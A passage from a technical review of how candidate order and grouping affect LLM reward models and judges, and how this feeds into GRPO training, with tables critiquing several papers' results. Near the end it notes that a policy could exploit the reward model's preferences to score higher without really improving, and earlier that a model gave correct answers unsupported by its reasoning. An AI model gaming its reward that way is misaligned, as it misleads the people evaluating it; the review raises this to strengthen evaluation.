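Wang and colleagues tested PINE on RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs in which the better answer is known. The table gives accuracy, in per cent, on the RewardBench reasoning pairs. The fourth column is the average of the second and third.

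| Model | Better answer first | Better answer second | Mean of the two | Random order | PINE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 80.3 | 66.0 | 73.2 | 65.3 | 73.4 |
| Llama-3-70B | 87.8 | 80.3 | 84.1 | 78.9 | 87.6 |
| Qwen-1.5-32B | 78.3 | 73.6 | 76.0 | 66.8 | 76.7 |
| Qwen-1.5-72B | 83.0 | 68.7 | 75.9 | 68.2 | 69.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 93.7 | 76.0 | 84.9 | 85.5 | 91.3 |
| Qwen-1.5-110B | 90.0 | 73.0 | 81.5 | 78.0 | 86.2 |

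The PINE paper reports gains over random order of 8 to 10 points in most cases. But accuracy in random order should be close to the mean accuracy of the two fixed orders, and for four of these six models it is lower than in either one. The paper does not explain why. Compared with that mean, PINE's effect ranges from a loss of about 7 points to a gain of about 6. On all of RewardBench, five of the six models stay within 1.5 points of the mean. PINE removes order dependence in pairs, usually without lowering accuracy, but the evidence for a large improvement is weaker than the reported gains suggest.

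On pairs, PINE took about twice as long as ordinary scoring. Scoring both orders and averaging takes about as long as PINE and is also exactly invariant, although an averaging baseline reached only 69.0% on the reasoning pairs with Llama-3-8B. PINE has a clearer advantage in larger groups, where averaging over a few orders leaves some error. On a question-answering task with 20 documents, PINE took about eight times as long as a single ordinary pass, and its answers were 2.0 points less accurate than the average over ordinary orders. With 10 documents, they were 1.2 points more accurate. Wang and colleagues suspect that the measurements of importance get worse as documents are added.

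### InvariRank: no candidate reads another

A simpler way to remove the effect of order is to block any candidate from attending to another. Bito and colleagues do this in InvariRank, a model that ranks films or books for a user.

1. The input contains shared context, here an instruction and the user's history, followed by all the candidates. An attention mask lets each candidate draw on the context and on itself, but not on other candidates.
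2. Every candidate gets the same starting position. If the context takes up positions 1 to 500, each candidate begins at 501, as if it were the only one.
3. A candidate's score is the average log-probability that the model assigns to the tokens of its text.
4. Training compares the scores in pairs. The loss has the Bradley–Terry form, with a larger weight on pairs whose swap would change the ranking measure more.

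Bito and colleagues compared InvariRank with a model that used the same score and loss but ordinary attention and positions. Both models ranked lists of 25 candidates. They measured quality by nDCG over the top ten, and stability by Kendall's τ between rankings from different input orders.

| Data and base model | Quality, ordinary | Quality, InvariRank | Stability, ordinary | Stability, InvariRank |
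|---|---|---|---|---|
| Films, Llama 3.2 3B | 0.849 | 0.817 | 0.886 | 0.988 |
| Films, Mistral 7B | 0.870 | 0.852 | 0.877 | 0.994 |
| Books, Llama 3.2 3B | 0.411 | 0.387 | 0.776 | 0.983 |
| Books, Mistral 7B | 0.462 | 0.417 | 0.741 | 0.985 |

Stability is slightly below 1, though the design should make it exactly 1. Rounding could explain this if it reorders candidates with nearly equal scores.

Both the mask and the shared positions matter. For films with the Llama model, the mask alone gave a τ of 0.919, and shared positions alone gave 0.539.

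### What the mask takes away

InvariRank scores each candidate using only the context and the candidate's own text, so it is a pointwise model, although it processes the whole group in one pass. Its scores are therefore invariant to both order and group composition, and it reads the context once instead of once per candidate. But a score can't reflect that toasts B and C make the same points, or that one translation of a notice contradicts another, because the training loss compares candidates only after the model has scored them.

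Bito and colleagues acknowledge that isolating candidates may discard useful comparisons. Their results for films with the Llama model are consistent with this, since nearly all the loss in quality came from adding the mask. The mask lowered nDCG over the top five from 0.768 to 0.730, and adding shared positions as well lowered it only slightly further, to 0.726.

Models that never trained with a mask lose much more accuracy. Wang and colleagues blocked attention between the two answers in Llama-3-8B, which cut accuracy on the RewardBench reasoning pairs to 55.9%. Also giving the answers shared positions brought it to 56.5%, compared with 73.4% for PINE. The model could attend to both answers only while writing its verdict, so it could not compare them earlier. Part of the drop probably comes from the unfamiliar attention pattern, because InvariRank, which was trained with a mask, lost far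 less.

### Learning from pairs, scoring alone

If the final model will score candidates separately anyway, a developer can use a pointwise model and compare candidates only during training. Song and colleagues do this in IRPM. For each annotated pair, the model writes four critiques of the preferred answer and four of the rejected one, each ending in a score, and never reads the two answers together. A critique of the preferred answer receives a reward of +1 if its score exceeds the rejected answer's mean score by more than a set margin, and −1 otherwise. The rule is reversed for critiques of the rejected answer, which must score below the preferred answer's mean by more than the margin to receive +1. If the rejected answer averages 5 and the margin is zero, critiques that give the preferred answer 7, 6, 5 and 4 receive +1, +1, −1 and −1.

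Training collapsed when the Bradley–Terry probability itself was the reward, as the scores spread further apart. *Think Before You Score* describes the same problem in a reward model for images, where preferred scores kept rising and rejected scores kept falling. A wider gap always increases that reward, even when the order is already right. That paper's fix also compares each score with the other answer's mean score, and the reward stops increasing once the gap exceeds the margin.

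These rewards are stable, but the scores can still depend on which pairs the developer chose. Suppose the annotated ranking is A, B, C, D, and training includes only the pairs A–B and C–D. With a margin of one point, scores of 6, 4, 8 and 6 earn the full reward on both pairs, even though they put C above A and D level with A.

IRPM nevertheless comes close to the best pairwise models. Its 32-billion-parameter version averaged 77.2% across four benchmarks, up from 73.8% before training. The strongest pairwise model in the comparison, built on the same base, averaged 81.8%. Averaging eight sampled scores per answer raised IRPM to 81.3%, partly because the share of ties fell from 8.2% to 0.47%.

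The extra samples cancel out IRPM's saving in calls. Without them, IRPM needs 8 calls for eight candidates, while a pairwise model that compares each candidate with four others needs 32. With eight samples per candidate, IRPM needs 64 calls, more than the 56 needed to compare every pair in both orders.

### When companions carry information

Pointwise scoring assumes that the right verdict on two candidates doesn't depend on the others. Li and colleagues built two tasks in which it does. In one, the model must pick the tool with the median fee. With fees of 10, 20 and 30, the right choice is 20, but if 5 replaces 30, it becomes 10. A pointwise model's scores for the tools with fees of 10 and 20 don't change between the two lists, so it can't be right both times. In the other task, the model must pick the one tool whose function isn't repeated in different words elsewhere in the list.

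Composition invariance is a defect in such tasks. A reward model would face a similar task if it were instructed to favor the toast least like the others.

Li and colleagues compared three designs, all built on the same two-billion-parameter language model. The first processes all the candidates jointly, and the second scores each alone. The third, Candidate Attention, turns each candidate into a vector separately. A small attention layer then combines information across the vectors, and a shared network scores each of them. The layer has no position encodings, so reordering the candidates only reorders the scores. In principle, the design combines order invariance with access to the other candidates.

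The table shows how often each design got both versions of a question right. "Familiar" questions are new examples with the same number ranges and wording as in training, and "shifted" ones use different ranges, functions and wording.

| Design | Training data | Familiar, both right | Shifted, both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint reading | general decisions only | 3.3% | 6.7% |
| Joint reading | half median and singleton tasks | 99.3% | 81.0% |
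| Candidate Attention | half median and singleton tasks | 8.6% | 0.0% |
| Pointwise | half median and singleton tasks | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Joint reading learned to use companions only when the training data required it. A groupwise reward model trained on ordinary rankings may therefore become order-dependent through joint reading without learning to compare candidates much. Candidate Attention mostly failed to use companions even when the data required it. In one run with a lower learning rate, it got both versions right on 79.3% of the familiar questions but only 3.3% of the shifted ones, so it can learn the relation, but what it learned didn't carry over. One possible reason is that a candidate's vector has to summarise the text before the model has information about what to compare it with.

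No design was best on all five existing benchmarks of decisions by AI agents, such as choosing a software tool or a button on a web page. On one benchmark of function calls, joint reading scored 83.6% and a pointwise model 71.3%, but most of that gap came from yes/no questions with no rival functions to compare. When the task was to choose a function, they scored 93.4% and 91.1%. Pointwise scoring led by about 21 points on one set of choices, largely because of one game in which the right move was almost always the same. Candidate Attention scored within half a point of the pointwise model on five of seven choice tasks.

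These results come from one small model and a single attention layer on top of finished vectors, so they don't rule out other order-invariant designs. In PINE, each candidate's tokens can attend to the full text of the other candidates at every layer, so candidates aren't summarized before they are compared. Wang and colleagues tested PINE only on models trained with ordinary attention, so we don't yet know whether a model trained with PINE's attention pattern would learn to compare candidates as well as joint reading does.

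## What happens when a policy is trained on these rewards

GRPO makes an output's training signal depend on the rest of its group, even when the reward model scores each output separately. Suppose four outputs have rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.224, so the third output's advantage is (0.6 − 0.5)/0.224, or about 0.45. If the fourth reward were 0.0 instead of 0.8, the mean would fall to 0.3 and the third output's advantage would rise to about 1.34, even though its reward is still 0.6.

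This dependence is intended. The group's mean reward estimates how well the policy usually does on the prompt, and training should reinforce an output more strongly the further its reward exceeds that mean. Problems arise when the rewards themselves change with the order of the candidates or with which candidates are grouped together.

### Which effects cancel

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) prove in *RRC* that adding the same amount to every reward in the group, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, leaves the advantages unchanged. Other changes to the rewards do alter the advantages, as the table shows for the four outputs above.

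| Change | Rewards | Advantages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 |
| Companions raise every reward by 0.1 | 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 |
| Companions raise only the third reward by 0.1 | 0.2, 0.4, 0.7, 0.8 | −1.36, −0.52, 0.73, 1.15 |
| First place in the list adds 0.3 | 0.5, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 | −0.51, −1.18, 0.17, 1.52 |

In the last row, the worst output overtakes the second. The third output's advantage also falls by more than half, although its own reward hasn't changed.

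A shift in reward cancels only if it is the same for every output that GRPO compares. The Ranking Reward Model of Niu and colleagues processes eight answers as two sets of four. If one strong answer worsens the ranks of the others in its set, the answers in the other set are unaffected, and GRPO treats the resulting difference in reward as a difference in quality. A common multiplier also doesn't cancel if the developer adds another reward, such as one for correct formatting, before computing the advantages.

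GRPO's rescaling magnifies order effects most when the outputs are equally good. If four outputs all deserve a reward of 0.5 but the reward model adds 0.01 to whichever is listed first, that output gets an advantage of 1.73 and the others get −0.58. A bonus of 0.3 would produce the same advantages.

If the order is random, each output is equally likely to get the position bonus, so the error is noise that slows training without pushing the policy in a particular direction. Independent samples from one policy are already in random order, so shuffling them is unnecessary. The bonus can bias the policy when a program orders outputs by something related to their content. For example, if a program lists outputs as they finish generating, short ones tend to come first, and a judge that favours the first place would teach the policy to write less.

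Some methods avoid part of the problem by rewarding ranks instead of scores. Evenly spaced rank rewards remove any effect that changes the gaps between scores without changing the ranking. But swapping two neighbours in the ranking changes their advantages by the same amount however close they are in quality. In a group of four, each one's advantage changes by 0.89.

### Ranking only the correct answers

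*Prioritizing the Best* (Jia, Zhang and Jiang, 2026) used a groupwise judge to train a model that answers questions about images. Rewarding only the final answer led the model to increasingly give correct answers that its written reasoning did not support. The paper's Groupwise Ranking Reward therefore gives each correct answer 1 point. A language model then reads all the correct outputs for a question together and ranks them by the quality of their reasoning.

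The judge may declare ties. Each correct output scores the share of the other correct outputs that it beats, with half credit for a tie, and the program subtracts the average score. If A ranks first, B and C tie, and D is last, the adjustments are +0.5, 0, 0 and −0.5. Added to the base reward of 1 for a correct output, these give total rewards of 1.5, 1, 1 and 0.5. Incorrect outputs get 0. Allowing ties partly protects against order effects, because when two outputs are equally good, the judge doesn't have to rank one above the other.

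Jia and colleagues compared the stability of groupwise and pointwise scoring by computing rewards four times for eight outputs to each of 500 prompts. The average variance of an output's reward was 0.026 with the pointwise judge and 0.016 with the groupwise one.

The repeats used the same fixed outputs, and neither the method nor the judge's instructions include shuffling. Only the judge's sampled text varied. The result is therefore evidence of stability when the judge is rerun, but it doesn't test stability when the outputs are reordered.

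Even the comparison of sampling noise is uncertain. The ranking reward of an incorrect output is always 0, so its variance is also 0. Jia and colleagues average the variance over all samples, which appear to include these outputs. If they do, and fewer than about 62% of the outputs were correct, the variance among the outputs that the judge ranked was higher than 0.026.

The results are clearer for the trained policies. The table shows their averages over five benchmarks with 500 questions each. The last column counts an answer only if it is correct and consistent with the reasoning.

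| Reward | Correct answers | Correct and consistent |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 49.0% | 47.3% |
| Correct answer only | 53.6% | 47.4% |
| Plus a model that scores each reasoning step | 49.1% | 46.8% |
| Plus a pointwise judge | 53.8% | 52.3% |
| Plus the groupwise ranking | 55.9% | 54.7% |

Groupwise ranking did best, but its lead over the pointwise judge has several possible causes besides reading the candidates together. Only the groupwise judge saw the reference answer. The pointwise judge could also reward incorrect outputs with plausible reasoning. Changing only the formula that turns ranks into rewards moved the groupwise result between 53.2% and 54.7%, a range more than half as large as the lead.

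### Wins against rivals and against fixed answers

Ranking-based reward construction (RRC) uses a pairwise reward model that writes out its reasoning and picks the better of two answers. RRC turns these judgments into rewards in two ways. Self-competitive ranking compares every pair of outputs in the group and counts each output's wins. Anchor-guided ranking compares each output with a fixed set of reference answers (anchors) and counts its wins.

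In the version with fixed anchors, an output's reward is the same whichever other outputs the policy has sampled. In self-competitive ranking, the reward depends on those other outputs, and the order of two outputs can depend on a third even when the verdict on each pair is perfectly stable. Suppose the model compares each pair eight times, and A beats B by 5 votes to 3, B beats C by 7 to 1, and C beats A by 8 to 0. RRC resolves such cycles by accepting the most lopsided verdicts first and dropping any that contradict them. The ranking becomes B, C, A, although A would rank above B if C were absent.

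Wang and colleagues trained policies from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with groups of eight outputs and eight anchors. Their baseline used the reward model's probability that an output is better than a reference answer from the current policy. On AlpacaEval 2, a test of open-ended instructions, the baseline policy won 35.8% of comparisons with GPT-4's answers. Self-competitive ranking raised this to 38.7% and anchor-guided ranking to 39.4%. With eight votes per pair, the figures were 40.0% and 41.3%. With a smaller reward model, the two ranking methods reached 35.8% and 36.4%, while probability baselines that made as many calls reached at most 32.8%, so extra computation alone doesn't explain the gains.

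Adding anchors also helped at first, but eight or sixteen gave most of the benefit, and results levelled off or fell slightly by 256. Wang and colleagues suggest that a set that large includes near-duplicates, which add little information.

The two answers are randomly assigned to the positions "Response A" and "Response B" to counter position bias. For comparisons with anchors, this may be worse than a fixed layout. Suppose being placed first adds 1 to an answer's log-odds of winning. If the new output always comes first, every output as good as the anchor wins 73% of the time, and GRPO largely cancels the shared advantage. With random positions, two such outputs may have different chances of winning, 73% for one and 27% for the other. The variance of a single result rises from 0.20 to 0.25, while the expected gap between outputs of slightly different quality stays about the same.

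Voting can also strengthen a position bias. Wang and colleagues collect the votes under identical inputs. If the order of the two answers is also the same each time, a 73% chance that a single vote favours the first answer becomes an 86% chance that it wins a majority of eight votes, with another 10% chance of a tie. Taking four votes in each order would use the same number of calls and favour neither position.

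### The luck of the draw

Tournaments save calls to the judge by comparing only some of the outputs with one another, so an output's score also depends on which others it is compared with. *Tournament-GRPO* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shuffles eight outputs, divides them into pairs or groups of four, and has a judge pick the winners of each. Winners earn a point and go on to the next round. The program repeats the tournament up to eight times and adds up each output's points.

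In a knockout of pairs, the second-best of eight outputs meets the best in the first round with probability 1/7. If that happens, it scores zero, like the worst output, even if the judge never makes a mistake. With groups of four and two winners each, a perfect judge always advances both of the top outputs, but they get the same score because the tournament ends when two remain. Repeating the tournament averages out the effect of the random draw but requires more judge calls.

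Yang and colleagues varied the group size and the number of repeats when training a model to write research reports. The table gives overall scores on a benchmark of such reports after one and two passes through the data.

| Repeats | Pairs, first pass | Pairs, second pass | Fours, first pass | Fours, second pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42.4 | 50.2 | 48.8 | 53.1 |
| 2 | 51.0 | 53.0 | 50.0 | 53.6 |
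| 3 | 52.3 | 47.8 | 42.6 | 46.0 |
| 4 | 46.3 | 55.0 | 49.9 | 50.3 |
| 8 | 47.0 | 53.8 | 41.2 | 55.1 |

The scores follow no clear pattern. Eight repeats with groups of four gave the worst of the ten results after the first pass and the best after the second. Averaged over repeats, the final scores for pairs and groups of four were almost equal, at 52.0 and 51.6. Variation between training runs probably hides any effect of group size.

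The best tournament setting finished 4.5 points above a policy trained on exhaustive pairwise comparisons, but the ten settings averaged only 1.2 points above that policy. This weakens the headline comparison.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026, *ArenaRL*) found that plain knockout tournaments are highly sensitive to the initial pairings, because good outputs can eliminate each other early. To seed the tournament so that the strongest outputs meet late, they first compare every output with one that the policy generates by always choosing the most likely next token. Their judge scores each pair in both orders and adds the scores.

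### A stored scale of answers

*RankBuffer* reduces computation further by keeping earlier answers as a scale for each prompt. The scale starts with four answers, ordered from worst to best. A judge uses a separate call to place each new output in one of the five intervals these answers create. If several outputs land in the same interval, the judge ranks them together in another call. The final ranking of eight outputs is converted into evenly spaced rewards from −1 to +1.

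This limits the effect of the other sampled outputs. For a given scale, two outputs in different intervals keep their order whatever else the policy has sampled, and only the order of outputs that share an interval depends on reading them together. The scale changes during training. The program adds outputs that fall beyond either end, adds a middle output when three or more share an inner interval, and removes inner answers that go unused for three passes.

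In the placement call, the stored answers are always listed in order of quality, with the new output last. A bias towards later positions would therefore affect every new output in much the same way. The second call lacks this protection, and *RankBuffer* specifies random ordering only for the competing methods.

The experiments trained Qwen3-8B with eight outputs per prompt. The score is an average over four benchmarks of open-ended writing and instructions.

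| Reward method | How it handles order | Calls per group, about | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise scores | one output per call | 8 | 53.1 |
| RRC, fixed anchors | random order | 56 | 51.6 |
| Tournament-GRPO, pairs, three repeats | random order | 21 | 56.8 |
| Win rate over all pairs | random order | 28 | 56.4 |
| RRC, self-competitive | random order | 28 | 57.7 |
| ArenaRL | both orders | 28 | 57.5 |
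| RankBuffer | fixed layout for placement | 9 | 57.3 |

RankBuffer came within half a point of the best method while using about a third as many calls and less than half as many judge tokens. Fixed anchors did worse than pointwise scoring here, although they had matched or beaten self-competitive ranking in most of the RRC experiments. The policy may have become better than the anchors, which were seven existing answers per prompt. Outputs that beat all seven receive the same reward. RankBuffer's scale supports this explanation, since by the end of training 82% of the answers in its top tenth were policy outputs added because they beat the previous best.

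The number of stored answers had no consistent effect. Starting with two, four or seven existing answers gave averages of 56.1, 57.3 and 56.4. When the policy generated the initial answers, the averages were 55.7, 55.3 and 57.2. Omitting the second call, which left outputs in the same interval tied, had a clearer effect. It lowered the average from 57.3 to 54.3, which suggests that fine distinctions within a group are useful.

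### The missing comparison

These experiments support rewarding relative judgements, but they provide little evidence on whether controlling the order of the judge's inputs improves a policy. *RRC*, *RankBuffer* and *Prioritizing the Best* report no pair of policies that differ only in input order. The main Tournament-GRPO experiments shuffle the outputs in every setting, and Xu and colleagues also randomise the order when they collect rewards from Rubric-ARM. Random ordering is a sensible precaution, but these experiments don't measure its benefit to the policy.

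The *RankBuffer* results come closest to testing whether judging both orders helps. ArenaRL and the win-rate method both use 28 calls per group, but ArenaRL judges 14 matches in both orders, while the win-rate method judges all 28 pairs in one order. ArenaRL scored 1.1 points higher than the win-rate method. But self-competitive RRC scored 1.3 points higher than the win-rate method, even though it also judges all 28 pairs in one order and is otherwise almost the same. A difference of about one point therefore can't be attributed to judging both orders.

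In both *RankBuffer* and *Tournament-GRPO*, the language model that supplied the training rewards also judged the final policies, so a policy that learned to exploit that model's preferences could score higher on the benchmark without really improving. Wang and colleagues used a different model as the final judge for AlpacaEval 2, which makes their gains there more convincing.

A direct test would train several policies with candidates shown to the reward model in a fixed order, several with a random order, and several with rewards averaged over both orders. All would use the same reward model and number of updates, and people or an unrelated model would judge the results. The test should include a condition in which order is related to content, such as listing outputs from shortest to longest. If the outputs are independent samples listed in the order the policy generated them, their order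 is already random, so the test would find no difference between fixed and shuffled orders even if the reward model were strongly biased by order.
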